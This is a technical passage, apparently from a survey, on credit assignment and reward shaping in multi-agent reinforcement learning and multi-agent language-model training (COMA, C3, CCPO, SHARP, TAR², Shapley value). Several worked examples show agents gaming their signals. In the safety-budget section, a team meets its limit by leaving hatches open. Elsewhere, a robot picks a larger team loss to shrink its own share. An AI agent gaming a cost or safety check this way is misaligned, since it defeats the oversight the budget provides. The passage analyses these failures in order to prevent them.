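The subtracted average is a baseline, a number that policy-gradient methods take away from the return to reduce noise. Foerster and colleagues prove that it leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The agent's update is proportional to $\nabla \log \pi_i(a_i)$, the direction that makes its chosen action more likely, multiplied by the credit signal. If $b$ is a baseline that doesn't depend on $a_i$, its average contribution is

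$$\sum_x \pi_i(x)\, \nabla \log \pi_i(x)\, b = b \sum_x \nabla \pi_i(x) = b\, \nabla \sum_x \pi_i(x) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

The action probabilities sum to one, so raising one lowers the others by the same total. A robot that receives the same bonus on both routes has no reason to switch.

COMA deals with the circularity of the Aristocrat Utility. The shifting average is a problem for a learner that stores a long-run estimate of each action's utility, because the estimates go out of date. COMA recomputes the average at every step, and the average's expected effect on the gradient is zero regardless of its value.

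The proof covers the baseline but not the critic $Q$. If $Q$ is wrong, so is the first term of $A_i$, and the gradient can point the wrong way. Foerster and colleagues prove that COMA converges to a local optimum, but only for a restricted kind of critic that learns from complete returns. Their experiments used a deep network that learned partly from its own later estimates, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply.

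COMA also inherits the flat regions of the team outcome, because its expected gradient is the same as the one from the shared return.

In the StarCraft tests, each unit had its own policy and could see only as far as it could shoot. The table shows the percentage of battles won, averaged over 35 training runs per method.

| Team | Separate critics (better of two versions) | Central critic, ordinary baseline | COMA | Hand-written rule |
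|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 56 | 83 | 87 | 35 |
| 5 marines | 63 | 71 | 81 | 66 |
| 5 wraiths | 57 | 76 | 82 | 70 |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 27 | 39 | 47 | 63 |

The ordinary baseline averages over all agents' actions, while the counterfactual baseline averages over only one agent's. Switching to the counterfactual baseline added 4 to 10 points. Switching from separate critics to a central one added more than that in three of the four scenarios. Much of COMA's advantage over independent learners therefore comes from the central critic having more information than a separate critic has. On the mixed team, a simple rule (run into range, then concentrate fire on one enemy at a time) beat all the learned policies on average. Foerster and colleagues also tried critics designed for larger teams and concluded that the obstacle to scaling was exploration, not the central critic.

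### Dr.Reinforce: learning the reward instead of the return

A critic is hard to train because its targets keep changing. The usual target for $Q(s,a)$ is the reward just received plus the critic's own estimate of future rewards, a technique called bootstrapping. That estimate changes as the critic learns and as the agents change their policies.

Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, avoid this by taking the difference of the immediate reward instead. If the reward function is known, their method, Dr.Reinforce, computes the Aristocrat Utility exactly at each step and adds up the results over the run. If it is unknown, a version called Dr.ReinforceR trains a network $\hat R(s,a)$ to predict the reward, and uses

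$$\Delta R_i = r - \sum_x \pi_i(x \mid s)\, \hat R(s, (a_{-i}, x))$$

The network $\hat R$ is trained to predict the observed reward $r$, which doesn't depend on the network's own estimates or on what the agents do later. This makes training an ordinary prediction problem, though the network still has to cover every joint action, as COMA's critic does.

Dr.ReinforceR's first term is also an observed reward, which limits the damage from a bad model. Suppose the bridge fails when two robots are on it, one other robot is already there, and ours takes the shortcut 1% of the time. The true penalty is 12 for the shortcut and 0 for the long route, but a model trained on few shortcuts might estimate 3 for the shortcut. COMA uses that estimate in both terms, so its signal differs by only 3 between the routes. Dr.ReinforceR subtracts an estimated average of 0.03 from the observed penalty, so its signal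 still differs by 12. An error in the average shifts the signal for both routes equally, so by the proof above it doesn't affect the expected gradient.

Castellini and colleagues extend that proof to runs of many steps, but they wrongly treat all the subtracted terms as independent of the agent's current action. The later terms depend on states that the action helped to bring about. Suppose a robot cracks a bridge on Monday and the bridge falls on Friday, whatever anyone does that day. The robot's difference cost is zero on Monday because there is no cost yet, and zero on Friday because replacing its action that day changes nothing. Its difference costs for the week add up to zero even though it caused the collapse. In general, each later term averages zero whatever the agent did before, so the expected signal covers only the immediate effect of an action. COMA doesn't have this problem,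 because Monday's $Q$ includes Friday's loss.

The experiments used two tasks on a 10-by-10 grid, with ten training runs per method. In one, rovers had to spread out over an equal number of landmarks without colliding. In the other, predators had to stay close to a randomly moving prey. Both tasks calculate a reward at every step from the agents' current positions, so they are a weak test of delayed effects.

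With three rovers, COMA and Dr.ReinforceR both learned good policies. In larger teams both fell short of the best performance, though Dr.ReinforceR did better than COMA. Dr.Reinforce, which had the true reward function, did well at every size. In the predator task, Dr.ReinforceR came close to Dr.Reinforce, while COMA, with five or eight predators, did worse than agents that learned independently from the team reward. Castellini and colleagues tuned the learning rates only on teams of three, which may have hurt some methods more than others in the larger teams.

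They also checked the models' predictions, both on situations that came up in play and on random states and joint actions. In the rover task, the reward network's errors on the random sample grew with team size. This is a serious weakness for any learned counterfactual, because the formula needs values for actions the agents seldom take, and when the outcome is harm, those actions are often the dangerous ones. Random errors that were equally likely to be too high or too low mostly cancelled out, but deleting some of the reward values badly distorted the signal, especially in the rover task.

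### What came after COMA

Both methods are now of historical interest. One later family, value factorisation, splits the team's estimated value into one part per agent. QMIX, a well-known example, assumes that an increase in one agent's part never lowers the team's value. That assumption can fail when, for example, a shortcut across a bridge saves time if one robot takes it but destroys the bridge if three do. MAPPO (Yu et al., 2022) kept a central critic but dropped the counterfactual for each agent. Its critic gives one value to each decision point, regardless of what the agent does there.

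Language models then made critics less attractive. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* notes that training a critic for them is often resource-intensive and unstable. Many researchers instead use GRPO, which generates several answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. MAGRPO extends this to teams but gives every message in a run the same score, which brings back the original credit problem.

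### C3: replacing a message and running the team again

COMA's average can't be computed for a language model, whose action may be a whole message, because nobody can list every possible message. But the model can write a few alternatives, and the team can try them. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a method called C3. Researchers were already re-running single language models from intermediate steps, and C3 does this for every member of a team.

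Suppose one model, the Reasoner, writes a plan for a maths problem and another, the Actor, follows the plan and gives the answer. C3 stores the text up to the point where the Reasoner is about to write. The Reasoner writes $n$ alternative plans, and the Actor finishes the job $c$ times from each. The value of plan $j$, written $\hat Q_j$, is its average final reward. Its credit is that value minus the average value of the other plans:

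$$\hat A_j = \hat Q_j - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq j} \hat Q_k$$

For example, take four plans with four continuations each:

| Plan | Correct answers out of 4 | Value | Average of the other plans | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1.00 | 0.33 | +0.67 |
| B | 3 | 0.75 | 0.42 | +0.33 |
| C | 1 | 0.25 | 0.58 | −0.33 |
| D | 0 | 0.00 | 0.67 | −0.67 |

In C3, the default is another message that the same agent might have written. C3 holds the later agents' policies fixed but lets their messages change in response.

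Chen and colleagues prove that the credit is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true value of the message minus the average value of the agent's messages at that point. This holds because each continuation is a fair sample of what would have followed, and the other alternatives are independent samples of what the agent would normally write. Leaving plan $j$ out of its own baseline keeps the baseline independent of the plan's estimated value.

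The proof needs one condition, which gives the paper its title. For every message $a$ that C3 might insert,

$$P(\text{rest of run} \mid \text{insert } a,\ \text{stored trace}) = P(\text{rest of run} \mid \text{insert } a,\ \text{full state})$$

The stored text must contain everything that affects what happens next. The teams in the experiments meet this requirement because every model's input consists of the question, earlier messages and fixed templates.

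### How noisy the credit is

An unbiased credit can still be far off in any one case. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the final reward after a given message, the variance of the credit is

$$\frac{\sigma^2\, n}{c\,(n-1)}$$

When the team succeeds half the time, four alternatives with four continuations each give a standard error of about 0.29, which is large for a credit that must lie between −1 and 1. The formula has no term for the number of agents. For teams with 2 to 10 decision points, the noise that Chen and colleagues measured was between 0.90 and 1.07 times the predicted value.

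That seems to solve the scaling problem that makes shared rewards noisy, but the signal can shrink even if the noise doesn't grow. Chen and colleagues split each set of continuations in half and measured how closely the two halves agreed in ranking the alternatives, using a correlation where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. They tested only the first message of each run.

| Team | Decision points | Variance of the alternatives' true values | Noise variance | Agreement between halves |
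|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, one turn each | 2 | 0.077 | 0.023 | 0.64 |
| Chain of three | 3 | 0.014 | 0.038 | 0.16 |
| Two agents, two turns each | 4 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.46 |
| Planner, two parallel solvers, integrator | 4 | 0.025 | 0.033 | 0.28 |
| Chain of five | 5 | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.15 |
| Chain of ten | 10 | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.01 |

In the chain of ten, the first agent only restates the problem. Its alternative messages lead to nearly the same success rate, so there is little to rank. Low agreement is partly a correct finding that the message didn't matter much, but it also means that detecting a small effect of an early message would take a great many continuations.

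### Re-running compared with a learned critic

With two agents, Chen and colleagues could compare C3 directly with a critic. They used Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight language model, for both roles. At each of 500 decision points, they collected four alternatives with four continuations each. They trained the critic on 400 of these points and kept the other 100 for testing. As a reference, they ran 16 fresh continuations from every alternative at the test points.

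C3's ranking of the alternatives correlated with the reference at 0.69, and the critic's at 0.29. Even a perfect method would score below 1 because the reference is noisy. A second set of 16 continuations correlated with it at only 0.73. The critic's correlation stayed below C3's even when the critic was trained on up to four times as much data.

C3 had an advantage in this comparison because it used four new continuations per alternative at each test point, while the critic had to judge from the text alone. Critics are appealing because judging this way takes little compute once they are trained. This critic was also a small text encoder, and a stronger model might do better. Still, it was poor at identifying the best message, and nobody could have measured how poorly it did without re-running the team.

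Chen and colleagues then used C3 to train the two-agent team. Each method learned from eight complete answers per problem. With messages limited to 512 tokens (words or parts of words), C3 scored 82.8% over five training runs on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. MAGRPO scored 74.5% and MAPPO scored 69.3%. C3's lead over MAGRPO was 8.28 points, with a 95% interval from 7.48 to 9.08.

Much of that lead depends on the length limit. With the longer limit of 2,048 tokens, the untrained team scored 88.5%, C3 reached 89.5% and MAPPO 88.9%. MAGRPO reached 89.0% before its training broke down and its score fell to 1.9%. C3's lead under the tighter limit may have come from teaching the agents to finish in time, as well as from teaching them better mathematics. With the longer limit, C3 had a clearer lead on AMC23, a harder set of contest problems, scoring 81.1% against MAPPO's 78.3%, but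 this comparison used only one trained model per method.

C3 also used 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO in the long setting (120 million against 191.9 million), even though it runs many counterfactuals, because it generates several answers from the same plan. It produced two plans and continued each one four times, which makes 10 messages, whereas eight independent runs produce eight plans and eight answers, or 16 messages. In a three-agent team, C3 used 32% fewer tokens than MAPPO.

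### Removing an agent instead

Other methods for language models use the agent's absence as the default. CCPO, from *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, trains a Thinker, which reasons about a problem, and a Solver, which answers it. The Solver answers once with the Thinker's notes and once from the question alone, and the Thinker's credit is the difference between the two rewards. Removing the Solver would leave no answer, so the Solver learns from a mixture of the team's score and its solo score.

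CCPO raised MATH500 scores on four models by 1.0 to 2.2 points compared with a shared reward under the same training algorithm. Other results were mixed. One model's score on AMC23 fell from 57.5% to 45%, and another model, trained with a different algorithm, scored lower on MATH500 with CCPO than with the shared reward. Each figure comes from a single run, and CCPO used extra computation, so the small gains are weak evidence in its favor.

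SHARP, from *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), trains a planner that splits a question into subtasks and hands them to workers with search tools. To credit a worker, SHARP masks its contribution and checks whether the final answer is still right. The planner's credit is proportional to the average of the workers' credits, with negative ones counted as zero. SHARP adds these credits to a shared reward for a correct answer and a small reward for valid tool use.

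SHARP's name refers to the Shapley value, which averages an agent's marginal contribution over all the orders in which agents could join. SHARP makes only one of those comparisons, between the full team and the team without one worker. Its worker credit is therefore a difference reward with absence as the default and, like other difference rewards, it can miss the contributions of redundant agents.

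SHARP averaged 32.6% on four question-answering benchmarks, against 30.8% for the best competing method. Removing each worker in turn roughly doubled the training time per batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds. After training, 13.0% of worker calls had positive credit and 4.4% had negative credit. The remaining calls, more than 80%, had zero credit. They include calls to useless workers and calls to useful workers whose work the rest of the team could replace.

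### What removal measures

Removing an agent and replacing its message measure different things. Suppose a Reasoner writes two kinds of plan equally often. The team succeeds 80% of the time with one kind and 60% with the other, for an average of 70%. Without any plan, the Actor succeeds 50% of the time. Compared with the Reasoner's average, the better plan earns +0.10 and the worse one −0.10. Compared with no plan, they earn +0.30 and +0.10. With $V$ for the average value of the agent's messages and $Q(\varnothing)$ for the value with the agent removed,

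$$Q(a_j) - Q(\varnothing) = \big[Q(a_j) - V\big] + \big[V - Q(\varnothing)\big]$$

The first bracket is the value of this message, which C3 estimates. The second is the value of having the agent present at all, which is 0.20 here.

Chen and colleagues treat the second bracket as a bias that arises because removal changes what the later agents read. They prove that the bias is zero if the agent's message reaches none of them, and otherwise is at most the range of possible later values multiplied by a measure of how much the later agents' input has changed. When the later agents read the message word for word, that measure is close to its maximum, so the bound allows a large bias but doesn't imply one. The bound doesn't depend on the number of runs, so more runs would estimate the worse plan's +0.10 more precisely without moving it closer to −0.10.

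The offset is the same for every message at a given decision point, so it doesn't change their ranking, but it distorts comparisons between agents and between one agent's messages at different points. A poor message from an agent the team needs can score higher than an excellent message from an agent it could do without.

To measure the offset, Chen and colleagues deleted the Reasoner's message at 150 decision points in a three-agent team. At 52 of these points, where the message strongly influenced the final answer and the alternatives had different values, the offset averaged only +0.02 on a scale where success counts as 1, but half of the values lay outside the range from −0.08 to +0.19. Some of that spread must be sampling error, since each estimate of the agent's average value comes from 16 runs. Replacing the message with an empty placeholder instead of deleting it made no detectable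 difference.

CCPO's paper proves that subtracting the reward for the Solver's solo answer does not bias the expected gradient. That answer doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote, so its reward is a valid baseline and COMA's proof applies. The subtraction shifts the rewards for all of the Thinker's messages equally, so on average it doesn't affect which ones the Thinker learns to write. It can add noise, however, and CCPO's paper shows that it reduces the variance only if the solo reward is closer to the best possible baseline than zero is.

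CCPO's normalisation further weakens the case for removal. For each question, CCPO generates several runs, pairs each with a separate solo answer, and subtracts the group's average credit. The average solo score therefore cancels out, and the solo answers contribute only random variation, which carries no information about the Thinker's messages. The cancellation isn't exact, because CCPO compresses large credit values before subtracting the average, but it is hard to see how removal could account for much improvement in the Thinker.

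The offset may be what someone measuring harm wants to know. Suppose one agent includes a customer's password in every draft it writes. Its alternative drafts are all equally bad, so C3 gives each a credit of zero, as would any comparison with the agent's usual behaviour. Removing the agent would reveal the leak, provided no other agent leaks the password too. So replacement suits training, as long as the agent sometimes writes something safer, and removal is better for finding out whether the team would be safer without the agent.

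### When a run cannot be repeated

C3's guarantee depends on complete records. Chen and colleagues require the trace to include the inputs, outputs, versions and side effects of every tool call, the contents of any lasting memory, and each decision about which agent acts next. If part of the system is truly random, a re-run can sample it again, but this adds noise. The guarantee no longer holds if anything else that affects the outcome goes unrecorded.

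Harm in the outside world often falls into this last group. Suppose a team of agents emails a customer a false promise, and the customer acts on it and loses money. The team can restore the text of the conversation, but not the customer's earlier state. Testing a different email would require the same person in the same circumstances, and repeating the original email would risk repeating the harm. A simulated customer avoids this, but then the credit measures harm in the simulation and is only as accurate as the simulation's model of how people respond. The estimate therefore depends again on a learned model, which re-running was supposed to replace.

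In the experiments with C3, CCPO and SHARP, agents get credit for success at a task, mostly a correct answer to a maths or research question. SHARP's paper calls a worker harmful only if removing it turned a wrong answer into a right one. In one example, the question was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781, and the worker accurately reported that formal parties did not yet exist. The paper presents this worker as harmful because, without it, the planner linked the governor, Thomas Jefferson, to the Democratic-Republicans.

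Serious harm is also usually too rare to learn from, unlike correct answers. Even in the maths experiments with two agents, Chen and colleagues had to leave out 174 of 500 decision points when they measured agreement, because at least one half of the continuations showed no difference between the alternatives. If one continuation in a thousand led to harm, a set of 16 would contain no harm about 98% of the time, and every message in it would then get zero credit.

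## Reward shaping in teams and what it leaves unchanged

When accidents are too rare to learn from, a designer can penalize a more frequent event, such as a near miss. This is a form of reward shaping, which means adding rewards or penalties to guide learning. The added signal reaches the agents sooner than the real outcome, but it can teach them the wrong thing. In *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues (2014) cite the example of an agent that was supposed to learn to ride a bicycle to a goal but learned to ride in circles because of the extra rewards it received along the way.

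### Additions that cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of shaping that avoids this problem. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi$, a function that gives each state a number for how promising it looks. When the state changes from $s$ to $s'$, the agent receives the extra reward

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent gains by entering a promising state and pays the gain back when it leaves. Over a run through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$, the discounted additions come to

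$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

When the discounted shaping rewards from a run are added up, every potential between the first and the last appears twice with the same discount, once added and once subtracted, so only the first and last remain. The first doesn't affect which actions are best, because no action can change where a run began, but the last can, as Grześ (2017) explains in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. In one example, an agent chooses between two final states with rewards of 0 and 100 and potentials of 1,000 and 10. Unless $\gamma$ is below about 0.1, shaping makes the agent prefer the state with no reward. The solution is to set the potential to zero wherever a run stops, even if the same state has another potential in the middle of a different run.

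Suppose a warehouse team opens and closes floor hatches as it works, and each open hatch is a hazard. The number of open hatches goes from 0 to 1 to 2 and back to 0. The potential is −2 per open hatch, and there is no discounting ($\gamma = 1$).

| Change in open hatches | Potential-based addition | Penalty of 2 per new hazard, no refund |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | −2 | −2 |
| 1 to 2 | −2 | −2 |
| 2 to 0 | +4 | 0 |
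| Total | 0 | −4 |

Suppose a repair that requires opening both hatches is worth 3 to the team, and skipping it is worth 0. Potential-based shaping leaves the repair's value at 3, but the penalty without a refund lowers it to −1, so the best policy becomes skipping the repair.

If the run stops with both hatches open, setting the final potential to zero still cancels the 4. The shaping terms were only there to guide learning, so if leaving a hatch open overnight is dangerous, that danger should be included in the team's real cost function.

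The shaping must also use the same discount factor as the learner. *SAT-MARL* (2020), a paper on training teams to meet specifications, used 1 for the shaping and 0.95 for the learner in most of its experiments. In the hatch example, this mismatch would leave a total of −0.29, which amounts to a small penalty for every step a hatch stays open. The paper reports that the mismatch had a negligible practical effect in its tests.

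Shaping can help even though its additions cancel. From any time $t$ onwards, the agent's shaped return is the true return for the rest of the run minus $\Phi(s_t)$. For a policy-gradient method this is a baseline, like the one in COMA, and it reduces noise if the potential predicts the true return well. Other learners store an estimate of each action's value. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) proves that, for such learners in teams, shaping with a fixed potential has the same effect as adding $\Phi(s)$ to the initial estimates, so a good potential helps in the same way as good initial estimates.

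### Which equilibria survive, and which one the team reaches

In a team, an agent's best policy depends on what the others do, so the guarantee concerns Nash equilibria, which are joint policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Devlin and Kudenko prove that potential-based shaping leaves the set of Nash equilibria unchanged. When the other agents' policies are held fixed, each agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem. Shaping shifts all its possible returns by the same constant, so its best responses stay the same.

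*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves that potential-based shaping preserves a game's equilibria even when each agent has its own potential. It also proves that the potential-based form is necessary, in that any other shaping function of this kind changes the equilibria of some game.

Shaping that preserves all equilibria also preserves bad ones, such as all four robots staying on a footbridge that collapses under the weight of two. Over a whole run, a robot's shaped return differs from the team's return only by a constant, so the signal is aligned: any action that raises the robot's return also raises the team's. But as with every aligned signal, a robot's return stays the same whatever it does when no single robot can change the team's outcome.

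Shaping can still affect which equilibrium the agents reach. Grześ describes a game that Devlin and Kudenko used to study this. The first agent picks one of two branches. On the risky branch, the agents score 10 if they choose matching actions and −10 if they don't. On the safe branch, they always score 9. The game has equilibria on both branches, but untrained agents that match half the time average 0 on the risky one, so they are likely to settle for the safe 9 before they learn to match. A potential that favours the risky branch can keep them exploring it for longer, and one that favours the safe branch can have the opposite effect.

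In Devlin and Kudenko's experiments, shaping changed how agents explored and therefore which joint policy they settled on. *SAT-MARL* notes that this change can make performance better or worse. *ARMS* (2026), which generates shaping rewards automatically for teams with sparse rewards, presents evidence that more exploration makes agents less likely to settle too early on poor behaviour.

This game also shows why the potential at the end of a run matters. With no discounting, if the mismatched outcome kept a potential of 25, it would be worth 15 to each agent. That is more than either original equilibrium is worth, so failing to coordinate would become a new equilibrium.

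### Combining shaping with difference rewards

A potential usually has to come from someone who knows the task. Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues avoid this by borrowing the counterfactual term from the difference reward, which is what the team would have achieved without agent $i$. Their method, Counterfactual as Potential (CaP), sets $\Phi_i(s) = G(s_{-i})$ and gives the agent

$$G(s') + \gamma\, G(s'_{-i}) - G(s_{-i})$$

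where $G(s')$ stands for the team reward after the move. The difference reward subtracts the other agents' performance after the move. CaP adds that performance when the agent enters a state and takes it back at the next step. From any point on, the agent's total is the rest of the team's return minus how well the others were doing at that point.

The potential depends on where the other agents are, so it may differ each time an agent returns to the same spot. Devlin and Kudenko, in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, had already extended the guarantee to changing potentials. The learner must compute the potential when it enters a state and use the same value when it leaves. With that rule, and a potential of zero at the end of the run, CaP preserves the equilibria of the team reward.

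The second method, DRiP, does the reverse. It starts with the difference reward and adds shaping from a hand-written potential:

$$G(s') - G(s'_{-i}) + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

DRiP keeps the equilibria of the difference reward. In a one-step game these are also the equilibria of the team reward, because the difference reward is aligned with it. Over several steps the two sets may differ, because difference costs can miss delayed harm. In the example of the bridge that cracks on Monday and falls on Friday, cracking the bridge can be part of an equilibrium under difference costs even when the team cost rules it out. Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues reach the same conclusion less directly, from the proof that only potential-based additions are safe in every problem. They recommend CaP where the guarantee matters and DRiP where performance matters more.

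CaP and DRiP were tested on a beach with five sections, each with room for seven agents. Each of the 100 agents could stay put or move to a neighbouring section. When each agent had one move, CaP did better than the plain team reward but worse than the team reward with a hand-written potential. With five moves, CaP did better than both. DRiP did best in both versions, and in the one-move version it converged 23.8 times faster than the difference reward alone.

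That speed is less impressive because the hand-written potential nearly encoded the best arrangement, which puts seven agents at each of four sections and everyone else at the fifth. It assigned agents to sections in those numbers and gave each agent a high potential at its own section. A different potential, which drew agents to moderately overcrowded sections, made final performance worse. Even with that potential, DRiP did about as well as the team reward with its best potential.

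A second experiment used a vaguer hint. Four agents started near the middle of a grid and had to observe four points near the corners, one of them worth five times as much as each of the others. The potential was an agent's distance from the centre, which correctly encouraged the agents to move outwards but didn't indicate which point was the valuable one. On a 10-by-10 grid, CaP again beat the plain team reward and DRiP came first. On a 100-by-100 grid where 5% of actions failed, DRiP did 196% better than the difference reward alone.

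Combining CaP with the difference reward typically gave worse results than the difference reward alone. Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues suggest that the two signals contain the same knowledge, so combining them only adds noise. A more specific problem is apparent in the formulas. The difference reward subtracts $G(s'_{-i})$ and CaP adds $\gamma\,G(s'_{-i})$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ CaP restores 90% of what the difference reward removes.

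### TAR²: dividing a late reward

TAR² learns its extra rewards from past runs. If the team receives a single reward $R$ at the end, agent $i$'s reward at time $t$ is

$$r_{i,t} = w^{\text{agent}}_{i,t}\; w^{\text{time}}_t\; R$$

The time weights sum to one over the run, and the agent weights sum to one at each step. In the first version, Kapoor and colleagues trained a network to predict a reward for each agent at each step from every agent's observations and actions and how the run ended. Training brings the sum of these predictions closer to the actual return. The network also learns to predict each agent's action, which makes its representation of the run more useful. A normalisation step turns the predicted rewards into positive fractions of $R$ when the agents learn from them.

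Kapoor and colleagues tested this version on three simulated football tasks and three battle tasks, withholding all rewards until the end of the run. TAR² reached higher returns than four other ways of redistributing the reward. In football it matched or beat agents that received real rewards at every step. Removing the normalisation made learning unstable.

These are good results, but the theory behind them is weaker. Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had already claimed that TAR² is equivalent to potential-based shaping. The 2025 version gives the potential explicitly as the total reward the agent has received so far:

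$$\Phi_i(s_t) = R \sum_{t' \le t} w^{\text{agent}}_{i,t'}\, w^{\text{time}}_{t'}$$

Its changes from step to step equal the agent's rewards, but it breaks two of the conditions above. It depends on $R$, which nobody knows when the agent enters the state. At the end of the run, it equals the agent's whole share of $R$ instead of zero, so by Grześ's formula the additions don't cancel.

How a team's loss is divided matters whenever an agent can influence its own share. Suppose a robot can choose between a behavior that causes a team loss of 10, of which it is assigned half, and one that causes a team loss of 12, of which it is assigned a tenth. If it minimizes only its own share, it chooses the larger team loss, because 1.2 is less than 5. It makes the same choice if it is penalized for the team's loss plus its share, because 13.2 is less than 15.

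Kapoor and colleagues also offer a proof that each agent's gradient keeps its original direction. The proof moves the agent's share outside an average over runs, which is valid only if the share is the same in every run. *Agent-Time Attention for Sparse Rewards Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by She, Gupta and Kochenderfer, gives a simple example of the underlying problem, in which agents that learn from their own shares have reason to behave differently from agents that all learn from the same redistributed reward.

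The revised version of TAR² has a separate normalisation step that keeps the team's total correct however poor the network's contribution scores are. This removes an important source of error, but it doesn't seem to answer the objection above, because each agent's own total can still vary when the team's total is fixed.

With only one agent, requiring the weights to sum to one is enough to leave the best policy unchanged. *RREDCoT* (2026) imposes this requirement when it spreads a single language model's final reward over its reasoning. According to the paper, several variants of GRPO break the requirement and so change the best policy. When the weights sum to one, the single model receives the whole return, whereas a member of a TAR² team receives only part of it.

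A team could keep the guarantee by redistributing the full return separately for each agent. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) shows how this works for a single agent in conversation. Each turn earns the change in a potential that is zero at the start and end, and the last turn earns the return minus the credit already given. If every member of a team learned this way, the equilibria would remain, but the agents' totals would add up to the team's return times the number of agents.

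### Near misses and the safety budget

A warehouse may have a serious accident only once in a thousand runs, but nearly every run has open hatches. A potential based on open hatches gives the agents some information about danger in every run. If the potential roughly tracks the real risk, the agents should learn to be careful much sooner than from accidents alone.

The difficulty comes when the team also has a safety budget, an upper limit on its expected cost. The learner then uses the cost both to improve the agents' behaviour and to check whether the team is within the limit, and many methods raise the price of harm when the check fails. Let $\Psi$ be the potential for costs, here +2 per open hatch. The shaped cost of a run is

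$$C' = C + \gamma^N \Psi(s_N) - \Psi(s_0)$$

Setting the final potential to zero preserves the ranking of policies, but a policy that exceeds the cost budget can still appear to meet it. Suppose a run starts with two hatches open, so $\Psi(s_0) = 4$. A true cost of 5 then appears as 1, which is within a limit of 3. To prevent this, the starting potential must also be zero, or the budget check must add it back. When both potentials are zero, the shaping terms cancel in every run. The expected cost, the chance of crossing a threshold and the tail severity are then unchanged, provided that the total uses the same discount as the shaping.

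If the discounts differ, the resulting error can reward dangerous behaviour. Suppose the shaping uses $\gamma = 0.9$ but the budget weights every step equally. In the hatch example, the shaping then adds 1.8, 1.6 and −4 to the cost, so the measured cost is 0.6 too low. Each open hatch lowers it by 0.2 per step. A team that leaves a hatch open for 50 steps and then closes it lowers its measured cost by 10, so it could meet its safety budget by leaving hatches open.

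A penalty with no refund causes the opposite error. A team that opens and closes four hatches without an accident records a cost of 8 and fails a limit of 3. Raising the limit to 11 would pass this team, but also a team that opens no hatches and has a true cost of 11. If near misses are worth limiting for their own sake, they should have a separate budget. Shaping can still be used when a problem has several objectives, and *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mannion, Devlin and colleagues, 2017) extends the theory to that case.

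The simplest safeguard is to train the agents on the shaped cost and check the original cost against the budget. This leaves the constraint unchanged, but the check is no faster, because estimating the rate of a rare accident still takes many runs.

### Keeping the best policy and measuring contribution

Suppose one robot opens both hatches and another closes them. If both learn from the potential in the hatch example, each receives −2, −2 and +4, for a total of zero. The robot that created the hazards gets the same +4 as the robot that removed them. The guarantee still holds, because it only requires that each robot's best responses stay the same, but the totals can't be used to identify which robot made the warehouse more dangerous.

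*MARS-RA* (2026) separates scoring agents' contributions from shaping their rewards. It uses multimodal models, which can interpret images as well as text, to compare what the agents in a team contributed, then turns the resulting scores into potentials so that they don't bias the learning objective. Because the scores are used this way, bad ones can't create a new equilibrium, though they may slow learning or lead the team to a worse existing one. It also means that an agent's total shaped reward contains no record of its score. Anyone who wants to know what the agents contributed has to check the accuracy of the scores themselves.

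With TAR², the agents' totals differ and sum to the team's return, but they don't measure marginal contribution. The network learns only from the team's return, so if two robots always act together, any split of the credit between them fits the data equally well. The fractions are also all positive, so when the return is negative, every robot gets part of the penalty, including one that stayed off the bridge and one whose inspections made a collapse less likely.

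## Dividing a joint loss among the agents who caused it

TAR² divides the team's return into shares that sum to the total, whereas difference costs can add up to far more or far less than the loss. Some purposes require shares that sum to the loss. If the robots have different owners, the owners' payments must add up to the repair bill. A designer who splits a team's safety budget into individual limits needs the limits to add up to the budget. An investigator may want to account for the whole loss without counting any of it twice.

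### The Shapley value

The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed the best-known rule for such divisions in 1953. Imagine that the agents join the team one at a time, in random order, and that each is charged for the change in cost when it joins. An agent's Shapley value is its average charge over all possible orders. Let $v(S)$ be the cost when only the agents in the group $S$ act as they really did and everyone else takes a default action. With $n$ agents,

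$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before agent $i$ in a random order.

Suppose the bridge fails once two robots are on it ($m = 2$), and three robots took the shortcut while the fourth took the long route. In any order, the bridge falls when the second of those three joins. Each of them is second among the three in a third of the orders, so each has a share of $12/3 = 4$. The fourth robot never changes the cost, so its share is zero.

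Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, list the properties that make this rule attractive. Four of them matter most here:

- Efficiency: the shares sum to the whole loss, or more exactly to the difference between the real cost and the cost if everyone had taken the default.
- Symmetry: two agents that add the same amount to every group have equal shares.
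- Nullity: an agent that adds nothing to any group has a share of zero.
- Linearity: if a run contains two separate losses, an agent's share of the total is the sum of its shares of each. (Tail severities of separate losses don't simply add up, so tail risk needs a different treatment.)

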